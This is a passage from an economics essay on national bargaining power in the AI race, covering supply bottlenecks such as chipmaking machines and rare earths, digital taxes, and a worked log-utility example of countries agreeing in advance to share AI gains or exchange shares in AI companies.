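Other countries control things the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates used its energy and money to get an agreement for a huge American-backed data-centre campus. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and by limiting exports of them that year it helped bring the US to a trade truce. Countries with large markets also have power over companies. In the earlier example, the monopolist still earns 1,225 after the sales tax, so it is better off staying in the market.

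Control of a supply bottleneck is worth more the longer the other side would take to find a replacement. An intelligence explosion could shorten that time drastically if AI designs substitutes and robots open new mines. A country with a bottleneck should therefore use it early to bargain for something that lasts. How much the country gains also depends on the terms. In 2020 Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore, which brought in many smelters, but Chinese companies own most of them and receive much of the profit. Shares in the smelters would have kept more of that profit in Indonesia.

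Countries with no such bottleneck have bargaining power only when they act together, so a common tax on digital services matters most to them. On their own, they can also introduce a domestic top-up tax and a VAT on AI, though neither will raise much where foreign companies book few profits and people spend little.

Uncertainty about who will win the AI race gives even the leading countries a reason to agree in advance to share the gains. Suppose the winner will have an average income of 100 and the loser 10. On the logarithmic measure, a 70% chance of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed income of 50. If both countries promise that the winner will give the loser 20, the outcomes become 80 and 30, and the same 70% chance is worth about 60. A country would refuse only if it thought its chance of winning was above 83%. The winner would want to break its promise, so the countries would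 do better to exchange shares in their AI companies before the race is decided. Each government could still seize the other's shares, but it would have to break its own property law, and its companies would lose their stake abroad.
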